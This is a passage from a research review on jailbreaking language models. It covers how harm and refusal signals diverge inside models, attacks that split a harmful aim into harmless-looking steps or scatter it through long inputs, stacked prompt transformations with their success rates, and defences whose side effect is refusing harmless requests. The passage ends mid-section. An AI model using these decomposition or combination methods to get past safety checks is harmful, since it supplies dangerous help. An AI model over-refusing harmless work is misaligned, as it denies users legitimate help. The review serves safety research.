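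A model can also detect harm and produce a refusal in different layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the harm signal is strongest in the middle layers and the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers. The directions for harm and refusal are almost unrelated, with a cosine of at most 0.10, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An added task could therefore affect refusal even if the model still detects the harm.

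Jailbreaks seem to exploit this separation in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Giving the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewriting the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as code weakened both. In all three cases, some harm signal appeared while the model was writing its answer, although it was weaker for the code disguise.

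None of the three methods adds ordinary tasks, so the study doesn't show which pattern a bundle of tasks would follow. The signals also don't fully explain refusal, since the rewritten requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was active.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to the question of weakly aligned tasks in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, on texts that ranged from harmless to harmful. Refusals of directly harmful instructions shared one direction in the model's activations. For refusals of ordinary tasks on sensitive text, the direction varied by task, and the average direction overlapped only partly with the shared one (cosine 0.41). Removing the shared direction cut refusals of harmful instructions from 68% to 20%, but had less effect on refusals of ordinary tasks.

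This pattern is consistent with gaps in training, because the model seems to have learned when to refuse partly task by task, rather than as one rule for all harmful text. The pattern doesn't show that missing training examples caused it. The harmful instructions also came from different sources than much of the sensitive text, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as an error, whereas Fu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues would count compliance with a request like that as the failure.

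For conversations, the evidence is mixed. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three small open models under three automated attacks. A harm direction separated attack conversations from harmless ones better in later turns, and best when the model had the whole history. This direction was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm, which counts against dilution.

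Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their classifier rated the final answer as less harmful when the model had more of the conversation. The two studies measured different things, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single exchanges and applied it to the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez took their most successful direction from the attack conversations and applied it to the user's messages. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages may simply be more explicit about the harmful aim.

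Both results could be right if information about harm builds up in the model but not in the form it learned to act on during safety training. That would be as much a gap in training as a case of competing demands. The answer may also vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares four models and reports that refusal follows harm in two and broader moral content in one, while the fourth is unclear.

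### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Dilution has the best experimental support, but only for mixed documents and older models. None of these interpretability studies tracked both signals while adding harmless tasks one at a time to the same harmful request. The table lists a proposed experiment for each explanation. Each experiment would keep the harmful request's original wording and use the same number of attempts in every condition.

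| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in training | Train a model to handle harmful text correctly in translation, then test it on other tasks and combinations | Refusal improves for translation but hardly changes elsewhere |
| Momentum | Keep the text of the conversation the same, but present the earlier replies as either the model's or the user's | Later compliance is higher when the replies appear to be the model's own |
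| Dilution | Replace the added tasks with harmless text of the same length that contains no instructions | The text weakens refusal about as much as the tasks did, and the harm signal falls |
| Competing demands | Keep the supplied text the same and increase the number of harmless instructions about it | Refusal weakens while the harm signal stays the same |

Husieva and Alvarez have already built some of the necessary controls. They put harmless filler turns before a harmful request to match the length of an attack, and put whole conversations into a single message. They used these controls to study the harm signal, but measuring refusal under the same conditions would test momentum and dilution with little new design work. The momentum test would need hundreds of conversations, not five, and should include some in which the earlier reply is a refusal.

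A fall in the harm signal wouldn't prove that dilution caused the model to comply, since the two could just happen together. A stronger test would keep the added tasks and restore the harm signal to its level for the plain request. If refusal returned, dilution would be at least part of the cause. If it didn't, the added tasks would probably be affecting a step between detecting harm and refusing. The test requires access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers could run it only on open models.

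The safety check also needs a better comparison. Researchers could add either the check or an unrelated instruction of the same length to the same bundle of tasks, then test each version on harmful and harmless texts. If only the check increased refusal, mainly for harmful texts, the models would be detecting harm that they otherwise fail to act on. If the check increased refusal for both kinds of text, it would mostly be making the models more cautious.

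## What if every part looks harmless and only the whole is harmful?

In the cases so far, the openly harmful content was in one place, either a document the user supplied or a request among ordinary tasks. A user can also split a harmful aim into parts that a model would have no reason to refuse individually. Suppose a safe opens with a six-digit code and two clerks each know half of it. Either clerk can reveal three digits without giving anyone access, but a person who asks both can open the safe.

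The parts compound here, since they are enough to cause harm only when combined. Information or completed actions accumulate, but the clerks needn't become any more willing to help, so this effect differs from the weakening of refusal described in earlier sections.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version with three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden one, *f*. A single rule makes *f* available to any agent that has both *u*₁ and *u*₂. An agent with only one of the two can never reach *f* and so passes a safety check, but two such agents, one with *u*₁ and the other with *u*₂, can reach it immediately when combined.

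Spera, who has a provisional patent on a related checking method, concedes that logicians and security researchers have long known this pattern. Spera also analyses 900 records of ordinary tasks that use several software tools, and about 43% contain a step that needs several earlier results together. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the analysis doesn't measure how often they lead to anything dangerous.

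*Runaway Reaction* (2026), which deals with add-on skills for agents, proves that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is also safe, because the combination includes everything each skill can do. But skills that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, because together they allow sequences of actions that none of them allows alone.

Testing every pair of components can still miss a harmful combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) identifies sets of three updates to the software surrounding an agent where each update and each pair passed the safety tests, but all three together caused a violation. With 100 components, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical.

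Answers to questions are a less clear-cut case, because each one may help a little. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers helps someone work out the answer to a forbidden question. If the person gave the correct answer a probability of *p*₀ beforehand and *p* afterwards, the leakage is

*p* log(*p* / *p*₀)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, even though both are ninefold, because the second leaves the person almost as ignorant as before.

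Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a service limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, the expected leakage from *k* separate answers is guaranteed only to be at most *k*ε, plus a further term if the answers depend on one another. Limiting each answer therefore sets no fixed limit on the total. They compare this to data privacy, where removing names from a dataset failed to keep people anonymous because a combination of ordinary details can identify one person.

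### A harmful aim scattered through one long input

In their February 2026 long-context study, Fu and colleagues tested whether models refuse a harmful aim that they have to piece together themselves. They made four versions of each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The control states the request outright. The others split the content into two, three or four fragments, and the four-fragment version omits a connecting idea that the model has to infer.

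The researchers gave 15 models the fragments either alone or scattered through text from old books, in inputs of about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The table shows attack success rates for some of these models, calculated from the published figures. The last three columns average the three fragmented versions.

| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Fragments alone | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
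|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Next | 0% | 56% | 36% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 19% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2% | 9% | 42% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| **Average of all 15** | **5%** | **45%** | **57%** | **58%** |

Twelve of the 15 models did worse at 64,000 tokens than with no surrounding text, but nearly all of the average increase had already appeared at 16,000. The newest of these models date from late 2025.

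Fu and colleagues' refusal rates can include partial or confused answers, because any response below the judge's top score counts as safe. A bigger problem is that the fragments can contain technical details that the control lacks. The control contains only a request, so the model must supply the harmful details from its own knowledge, while with the fragments it may only have to combine what the user provided.

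Models often process harmful text that a user supplies even when the harm is obvious, as the translation and summarization results showed. So some of the gap between 5% and 58% could come from who supplied the content rather than from whether the model had to infer the aim. A better control would include the same details but state the harmful aim openly.

The fragments also weren't all harmless. A separate model checked the 300 sets and found that no fragment contained the complete request, but 161 sets had at least one fragment with some sign of harm. If anything, this makes the failures look worse, because for about half of the inputs the tested model had a hint in a single fragment.

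### Do models work out the aim and then refuse?

Fu and colleagues also scattered harmless aims through text in the same way, and GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed them 95% to 100% of the time. Every published figure is a multiple of five, so there may have been only about 20 cases per condition. Still, Gemini 3 Flash gave fully harmful answers to 94% of the scattered harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, so it could clearly combine the fragments.

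A model could combine the fragments without recognizing that the result was harmful, or it could recognize the harm and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, the researchers classified the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on 16,000-token inputs. Users can set how much this OpenAI model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe response | Complied without recognising the harm | Complied despite noting a risk |
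|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13% | 10% |

At low effort, the model did not recognise the harm in most of its failures. Extra reasoning removed most of these cases, and the model had noted a risk in about four out of ten of the failures that remained at high effort. Both explanations seem partly right, at least for this model. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, though, since a model may recognise a risk without writing it down.

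GPT-oss-120b also improved with more reasoning. At 64,000 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 88% at low effort to 60% at medium and 37% at high. Without surrounding text, it fell from 28% to 9% and then 8%, so most of the benefit of high effort came with long inputs.

### Aims spread over separate requests

Kothamasu and colleagues tested what happens when each part arrives in a new conversation, using 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, in a simulated office. They gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then as separate steps. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, but their changes to files and databases remained in place.

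Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks came as separate steps, these agents refused at least one step in only 6% to 17% of the tasks. Their attack success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

Three safety filters classified about 97% of the steps as harmless when given each step alone. The tasks had six steps on average, so if each step independently has a 3% chance of looking harmful, about 17% of tasks will contain at least one that does (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). The agents refused no more often than that, so there is little sign that they detected the larger aim. However, the researchers designed the steps to look harmless, and harmful aims outside the benchmark may be harder to split into harmless-looking steps.

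Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise in success. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of tasks when they were presented whole. Among the tasks it did not refuse, its success rate rose from about 21% to 33% when they came as steps. A series of steps supplies a plan, which the agent otherwise has to make. The fall in refusals is therefore better evidence about safety than the rise in success.

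In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge instead of actions. They wrote 50 hard multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, keeping only questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards then tried to answer them by asking a stronger model separate, harmless-looking questions. The table gives the share of the original questions answered correctly, as a range across two versions of the method.

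| Stronger model | Asked directly | Through separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 45–51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 42–46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 53–66% |
| o3 | 31% | 52–69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 68–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 79–82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81–82% |

Asking separate questions helped most with the models that had been most likely to refuse. When Brown and colleagues tried the method on questions that a model would answer anyway, it lowered accuracy. This suggests that the method helps by avoiding refusals, not because breaking a problem down generally helps. Extra attempts don't explain its advantage over conventional jailbreaks, since each method could make up to twelve calls per question. The best jailbreak reached only 19% on GPT-5.

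The increase from 1% to about 50% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. A refusal scores zero, but a person who gets one can still guess among the four options and be right 25% of the time. The gain over guessing is therefore about 20 to 26 percentage points. GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the separate questions, so it evidently didn't treat many of them as harmless.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 600 harmful aims, with five questions for each, to compare how useful different models' answers were after another model had combined them. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models' answers tended to be more useful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 2% of the questions and partly refused 19%, the highest partial refusal rate of any model. Its combined answers still did well in the comparison, so a model that declines part of a question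 may still give enough information to help an attacker.

This experiment ranks the models but doesn't show how dangerous any of the combined answers were. The judges were language models, and some pairs of them agreed poorly. Liao and colleagues also prove that the risk from *k* combined answers differs from the risk already implicit in the training data by at most √(*k*Δ/2), where Δ measures how far the model's answers are from the training distribution. Because these risks are probabilities, they can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative for five answers only if Δ is below 0.4 for a whole answer. Δ is probably far larger than that for a real model that writes several paragraphs.

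None of these studies measures how common such misuse is, and Liao and colleagues point out that doing so would require private logs from the companies. A few cases are known. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers split their work into separate tasks for Claude Code. Brown and colleagues describe a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT several narrow questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case shows how ordinary such questions can look, but it doesn't show that the answers made much difference.

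### The cost of suspecting combinations

If checking the parts separately isn't enough, a service could try to judge them together. This is difficult because most collections of harmless requests are also harmless as a whole. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, with the unstated aim of building a robot.

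Suppose one collection of requests in 10,000 serves a harmful aim, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful collections but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million collections, it would catch 90 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any rare form of misuse creates the same problem.

Banning certain parts is no easier. A proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses two groups of agents in which each member of one group is unsafe with exactly one member of the other. Any list of approved agents that includes every agent with a safe pairing will also allow at least one unsafe pair. Banning one agent from each unsafe pair would also block many harmless combinations.

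Glukhov and colleagues show the same trade-off for information. In one defence they propose, the service returns the real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. If a single answer could leak as much as the service allows in total, protecting against ten independent questions means giving the real answer only one time in ten, even to harmless users who ask the same questions. Other defences may waste less, but the paper proves that any defence that limits leakage in this way also limits how useful the answers can be.

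The practical evidence is also discouraging when a service can't tell which requests belong together. In that setting, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that none of ten defences reliably stopped harmful combinations while refusing at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces.

For a single long input, Fu and colleagues added an instruction to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. Whether this leads to more refusals of harmless questions seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.2's share of safe responses to inputs with scattered harmful aims rose from 78% to 99%, but its refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects rose from 2% to 13%. GPT-4.1's share of safe responses rose from 20% to 76%, and its refusals of harmless questions fell slightly, from 3% to 2%.

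Extra safety training had a worse side effect in a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One training method cut the attack success rate on scattered aims from 66% to 18%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 41%. Those prompts came from XSTest, a set of short questions that sound dangerous but aren't, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a harmless collection of fragments. The researchers could measure that by rerunning the scattered harmless aims from their reconstruction test with each safety measure in place.

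## Are combinations stronger than single-prompt jailbreaks?

### What each kind of prompt obtains

A single-prompt jailbreak usually seeks new content, such as instructions the user doesn't have, while a request to translate or summarise a harmful text mostly returns what the user supplied. Their success rates therefore can't be compared directly. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 61% for harmful translations and 4% for harmful requests stated outright, but this doesn't mean translation is fifteen times as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

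*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks and finds that models keep their abilities when jailbroken. However, its scores use the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. Someone who had to pick one strategy in advance would score several percentage points lower on most of the jailbreaks.

A fair comparison must test combinations and single-prompt jailbreaks with the same goal, requests and number of attempts. The studies closest to this combine prompt transformations rather than tasks.

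### Twelve transformations and 132 pairs

Bugnot and colleagues ran the broadest test. They built 12 transformations, including translation, paraphrase, role play and fictional framing, and had a language model carry out each one. They applied every transformation to the 520 AdvBench requests, first alone and then in all 132 ordered pairs, and sent the transformed requests to DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

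One transformation was far stronger than the rest. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, and the last row is a new calculation from the published figures.

| Transformation used alone | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| Next best | 16.3 | 24.4 | 13.9 |
| Average of the 11 others | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

To count as successful, a pair of transformations had to meet two conditions, completeness and validity. A prompt was complete if its final version still showed both transformations, and Bugnot and colleagues dropped any pair with fewer complete prompts than the median for that model, which was 134 out of 520 for DeepSeek. Many pairs failed this condition. For instance, when the first step disguised the characters of the request, the second step usually either left no recognisable trace of the disguise or did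 not transform the prompt. A pair was valid if its success rate on complete prompts was higher than that of either transformation alone.

Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions. No pair beat both of its parts on all three models. The completeness filter had already removed about half the pairs, so the success rate among the rest was roughly 10% to 28%.

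Whether adding fictional framing counts as a gain depends on the baseline. Pairs that ended in fictional framing often did much better than their first transformation alone, but consistently worse than fictional framing alone. Pairs that began with fictional framing also generally did worse than fictional framing alone. One of the paper's tables marks a gain on all three models for a pair that ends in fictional framing. That gain must be relative to the first transformation only, since it would otherwise contradict the finding that no pair improved on all three models.

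Some transformations seem to have interfered with each other even when both were still present in the prompt. Chains that combined prompt injection (an instruction to ignore earlier instructions) with one of four other transformations kept traces of both in an average of 338 prompts, but succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Used alone, those four succeeded about 5% of the time on average across the three models. Adding the injection apparently made them less effective, perhaps because it is an old and easily recognised trick.

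### How many of the improvements could be luck?

Each pair and each single transformation seems to have had one attempt per request, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. Chance might explain them, because the validity test accepts any margin, however small, and Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests.

The study found at most 18 improvements among the roughly 66 pairs left after filtering, fewer than we would expect by chance if every pair were really just as strong as its stronger part. If the weaker part were far behind, the pair would still come out ahead about half the time, giving about 33 improvements. If the two parts were equally strong, the pair would have to beat both, which would happen a little over a third of the time and give about 25.

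So the number of improvements is not evidence that any pair is truly better than its stronger part. It suggests that most pairs are truly worse, because otherwise chance should have produced more improvements.

Individual pairs could still have real effects. With 134 complete prompts and success rates around 15%, a gain of up to about seven points is within ordinary sampling error, and picking winners from 66 candidates requires a larger gain still. Bugnot and colleagues describe some gains as substantial, and these may well be large enough. Three pairs with the same second transformation succeeded on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though not on GPT-4 Turbo, and that shared pattern looks less like luck. Testing the winning pairs on new requests would take little work and show whether their effects are real.

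The comparison also probably favours the pairs, because a pair's rate covers only the prompts in which both rewritings worked, while each single rate covers all 520 requests, including any where the rewriting failed. However, the requests that remain for a pair could be harder ones. The classifiers that check for each transformation were right about 92% of the time, so if their errors are independent, both checks are right for only about 84% of prompts. A better design would score each transformation alone on the same requests as the pair.

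The study also doesn't compare the combined prompt with two separate prompts that each use one of the transformations. A pair that beats either transformation alone may still succeed on fewer requests than the two separate prompts do between them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, along with the best and average rates.

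All three models were old when the paper came out. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because models that block nearly everything would leave no differences to study. They also stopped at two steps and didn't let the attacker adapt to the model's responses, so they regard their result as a lower bound on the threat, since longer or better-chosen chains might work where these failed. Still, the result is fairly strong evidence against the idea that stacking tricks usually helps.

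### Combinations that beat their best part

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *EquaCode*, report a much more favourable result for a combination they designed as a whole. Their method restates a request partly as an equation and partly as a programming exercise. They tested each part alone and both together on 50 AdvBench requests, with one query per request, so the combination can be compared with its stronger part at an equal number of attempts.

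The paper doesn't calculate what the two parts would achieve if they worked independently, so the fourth column below does. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Equation only | Code only | Both, expected | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 26 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 54 | 68 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 66 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 54 | 69 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
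| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

For GPT-4o mini the excess is 36 points, about four standard errors, so the parts clearly compound. They probably also compound for GPT-4o and GPT-4, where the excess is between two and three standard errors. There is no sign of compounding for the other three models, but two of them already complied with nearly everything, so none could appear. On GPT-4 Turbo the combination only equals the code part, although Liang and colleagues say it outperforms each part on every model.

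This is the best evidence in the literature on transformations that a combination can exceed the separate effects of its parts, but it has some weaknesses. An automated judge scored the responses, and false alarms may be more likely when the output is a program. Each "part" is what remains after removing half of a prompt built to work as a unit, so an attack designed to use only one part might have done better. The models are also old, as in the work by Bugnot and colleagues.

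The combination's four-point lead over the best earlier jailbreak is weak evidence that combining strategies beats a good single strategy. Across all 520 requests and six models, the combination had an average success rate of 79.0%, against 74.9% for the best of 15 earlier methods. Liang and colleagues took the earlier methods' results from another paper instead of rerunning them. The best earlier method also had up to 16 variants to choose from, which may have helped it. On Llama 3.1 405B, the hardest model to attack, that method succeeded 27.5% of the time and the combination 17.9%.

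The idea that combinations are especially potent is older. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, making one attempt per request and labelling the responses by hand. On 32 requests, their simplest combination, which used three techniques, succeeded 18 times (56%) on GPT-4, while the best of the three alone succeeded 11 times. On Claude the figures were 21 (66%) and 12. If the techniques worked independently, you would expect the combination to succeed about 61% of the time on GPT-4 and 48% on Claude. With only 32 requests, neither result differs clearly from that prediction.

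The largest combination succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests on GPT-4 and 26 on Claude, well above any single technique. But the techniques it added made little difference on Claude, where a smaller combination had succeeded on 27. On a separate set of 317 requests, the largest combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude, compared with 86% and 89% for the smaller one.

Adding parts can also make a prompt too hard for a model to follow. The combinations didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that often couldn't decode the disguised text, even though popular role-play prompts succeeded on up to 97% of requests to it. Wei and colleagues expected vulnerability to complicated attacks like these to grow as models became more capable.

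They also report a 100% success rate for an "adaptive" attacker on all three models. This figure counts a request as a success if any of 28 methods works, so it measures the effect of having 28 tries, not the effect of combining methods in one prompt.

### When the second ingredient is more attempts

*Depth, Not Breadth* uses "composition" differently, to mean combining a transformation with a budget of 100 attempts. The researchers tested three open models behind a defence that makes the model check each request before answering. One attempt with the transformation succeeded at most 4.7% of the time. A hundred attempts with random character changes succeeded for at most 3% of requests. The transformation with 100 attempts succeeded for 67%, 22% and 15% of requests on the three models, which the paper presents as 9 to 68 times the sum of the parts.

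Repetition accounts for that ratio, so it isn't evidence of strong compounding. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the single-attempt rates would imply success rates of about 99%, 83% and 20% after 100 attempts. All three observed rates are lower, presumably because some requests almost never succeed. The transformation does matter, since repeating the plain requests 100 times on one model succeeded for only 7% of them, but the overall result is evidence for one strong component used many times.

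Measuring success after 100 attempts also obscures a large difference between the two attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, the transformation succeeded on about 50% of individual attempts and the character changes on 11%. After 100 attempts, the transformation had succeeded on 95% of requests and the character changes on 89%.

### Gains that the evidence can't support

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, reports that combining two kinds of prompt injection raises the success rate to 97.6%. Nobody measured this figure. Wang measured ten kinds of attack separately and then calculated the rate for each pair with a formula:

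combined rate = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂ + ε

The first three terms are the usual prediction for independent effects. The last, ε, is a "synergy bonus" of between 0.04 and 0.14 that Wang adds according to how well the two attacks seem to complement each other. For the pair with the highest rate, *P*₁ is 0.76 and *P*₂ is 0.44, so the independent prediction is 0.866 and the bonus adds the other 0.11. The formula always gives a pair a higher rate than either attack alone, and because it assumes synergy, its output is not evidence of synergy.

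Even the independence terms are doubtful here, because they count the combined prompt as successful if either attack would have succeeded alone, as though the attacker had sent two prompts. A filter that blocks anything suspicious would let the combined prompt through only if it missed both techniques, which would happen about 33% of the time (0.76 × 0.44). The true figure could be higher if one technique hides the other, but that would have to be tested.

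Wang tested the single attacks on a rule-based simulation of an email assistant, not on a language model. An attack "succeeds" when it passes the filter, so every attack scores 100% when there is no filter. The results are evidence about those filtering rules, but they don't show whether a model would comply with a combined prompt.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% (one of seven categories of harm) with individual methods to 71.4% (five of seven) with three framing techniques combined. They prepared ten prompts per category but don't give success rates over the 70 prompts. If the combination made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still arise about one time in twenty.

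The paper also reports results for only one of the three techniques on its own, so we can't tell whether the combination beat the best single technique. One of the pairs already reached five categories, and adding the third technique didn't raise the number. The paper says success increases with the number of techniques, but one especially effective pair would explain these results just as well.

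*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) describes a system that chooses combinations of strategies across text and images. The system reportedly achieves a 100% success rate with an average of 1.9 queries. The ablation compares its planner with random selection and with no planner, which tests whether choosing strategies carefully helps, but not whether combining several works better than using the best one alone.

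### A theory in which the attacker's advantage grows

Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, make this point mathematically. In their model, an attacker hides a harmful aim by using *k* "skills", such as a role or a metaphor, from a list of *n*. The number of possible combinations is

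*N* = *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)

The defender divides a limited budget of effort, *c*, among pairs of an aim and a combination. The effort spent on a pair equals the probability of catching it, up to a maximum of 1. The attacker knows where the defence is weakest and attacks there. Any prompt that gets through counts as a complete success. In the simplest version of the game, effort spent against one combination does not protect against any other.

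Because the attacker always picks the least protected combination, extra protection on the others is wasted. The defender therefore does best to spread the effort evenly. The budget is too small to cover every combination fully, so all of it goes to the most likely aim, which has probability *p*. The attacker's success rate is then

*J* = 1 − *cp* / *N*

In a case with one aim (so *p* = 1), a defence budget of 5 and a list of ten skills, using one skill at a time gives 10 combinations. Each gets half a unit of the defender's effort, and the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. Using two skills gives 45 combinations and a success rate of 89%, and using three gives 120 combinations and a rate of 96%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a defender can't keep up by adding capacity, and they propose a defence that misleads the attacker about which combinations work.

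The number of combinations grows with *k* until *k* is half the length of the list, then falls. Using all ten skills at once leaves only one combination. So for the advantage to keep growing, the list has to get longer too.

The most important assumption is that protection against one combination never carries over to another. If it carried over completely, a single unit of effort would stop every combination, and the attacker in the example would get nothing from the same budget. The model can thus give 96% or 0%, depending on how well defences generalise. Real safety training surely falls somewhere in between. Wu and colleagues allow for partial carry-over in an appendix, but their formula covers only the case with no carry-over.

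The appendix also drops the assumption that every prompt that gets through is equally useful. If each added skill makes the answer vaguer or harder to decode, there is a best number of skills, beyond which the attacker loses more in usefulness than they gain in stealth. If each skill in the example preserves 70% of the answer's value, one skill is worth 0.35 to the attacker, two are worth 0.44 and three are worth 0.33. This version seems more realistic, and it predicts that moderate combinations pose the greatest risk.

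The experiments give the prediction limited support. On GPT-3.5, Wu and colleagues measured how often a response both passed a filter and helped with the harmful aim.

| Skills used at once | Skills to choose from | Helpful responses that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 5 | 31% |
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% |

Having more single skills to choose from made a large difference, but using two at once added only five points, from 45% with ten single skills to 50%. There are no error bars, and with 100 aims that gap could be noise. The simple formula, fitted to the 45% result, predicts about 88% for two at once. The shortfall could come from a loss of usefulness or from protection that carries over between combinations.

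The number of attempts is a problem here too. The attacker sends five test prompts for each combination of skills and aim, finds the weak points, and then sends 20 more prompts per aim. A longer list therefore gives the attacker more chances to find a weak point.

Wu and colleagues also compare their attack with four existing jailbreak methods. It did better on three of four models, including GPT-4, where it scored 52% against 31% for the best alternative. But this version of the attack used one skill at a time, so the comparison shows the value of searching for the right skill for each request, but not whether combining skills works better.

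### Comparing the kinds of combination

The skill an attacker needs also varies. Designing a combination like the one in *EquaCode* takes some expertise, but reusing it takes very little, since the same template works for any request. People can also improvise combinations. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students on an AI course attacked a small Italian model in two-hour sessions. They produced 1,364 conversations, about one per student every four minutes, and the researchers labelled which techniques each conversation combined. This shows that such students can produce attempts quickly, although their targets included bias and a hidden word as well as dangerous information.

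The case for combinations is therefore strongest when someone designs the parts to work together, and weak when they chain transformations without considering how they interact. For ordinary added tasks, the evidence either concerns text the user already has or doesn't separate the effect of combining tasks from the effect of making more attempts. The table compares these kinds of combination with a single prompt.

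| Kind of prompt | What the user obtains | Attempts in the main tests | Skill needed | Gain over the best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt jailbreak | New content | From one to 100 or more | Low to reuse, often high to invent | Not applicable |
| Preparatory tasks in a conversation | Mostly the supplied text in another form | One, after one or two earlier tasks | Very low | Yes for most tasks on Llama 2, with compounding for some |
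| Harmful request bundled with ordinary tasks | New content | Up to 101, against one direct request | Low, with a second model to write the prompts | Unclear, because no control had equal attempts |
| Two transformations chained without design | New content | One | Low | Rare, and possibly due to chance |
| Transformations designed to work together | New content | One | High to invent, low to reuse | Clear on several older models, with compounding on some |
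| Aim divided into harmless-looking steps | New content or completed actions | One request per step, plus any retries | Some planning, which a model can do | Large gain over the undivided request |

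## Which defences work against combined tasks?

### Training a model to refuse more tasks

If a model refuses to translate a harmful document but agrees to summarise it, the obvious remedy is to train it to refuse both. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Cross-Task Defense*. They collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and had Llama 2 write a refusal for each. They then trained Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B on between 10 and 2,000 of these refusals, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers.

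In the main runs, all the refusals were for the same task. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful documents on which the trained models performed the other four tasks.

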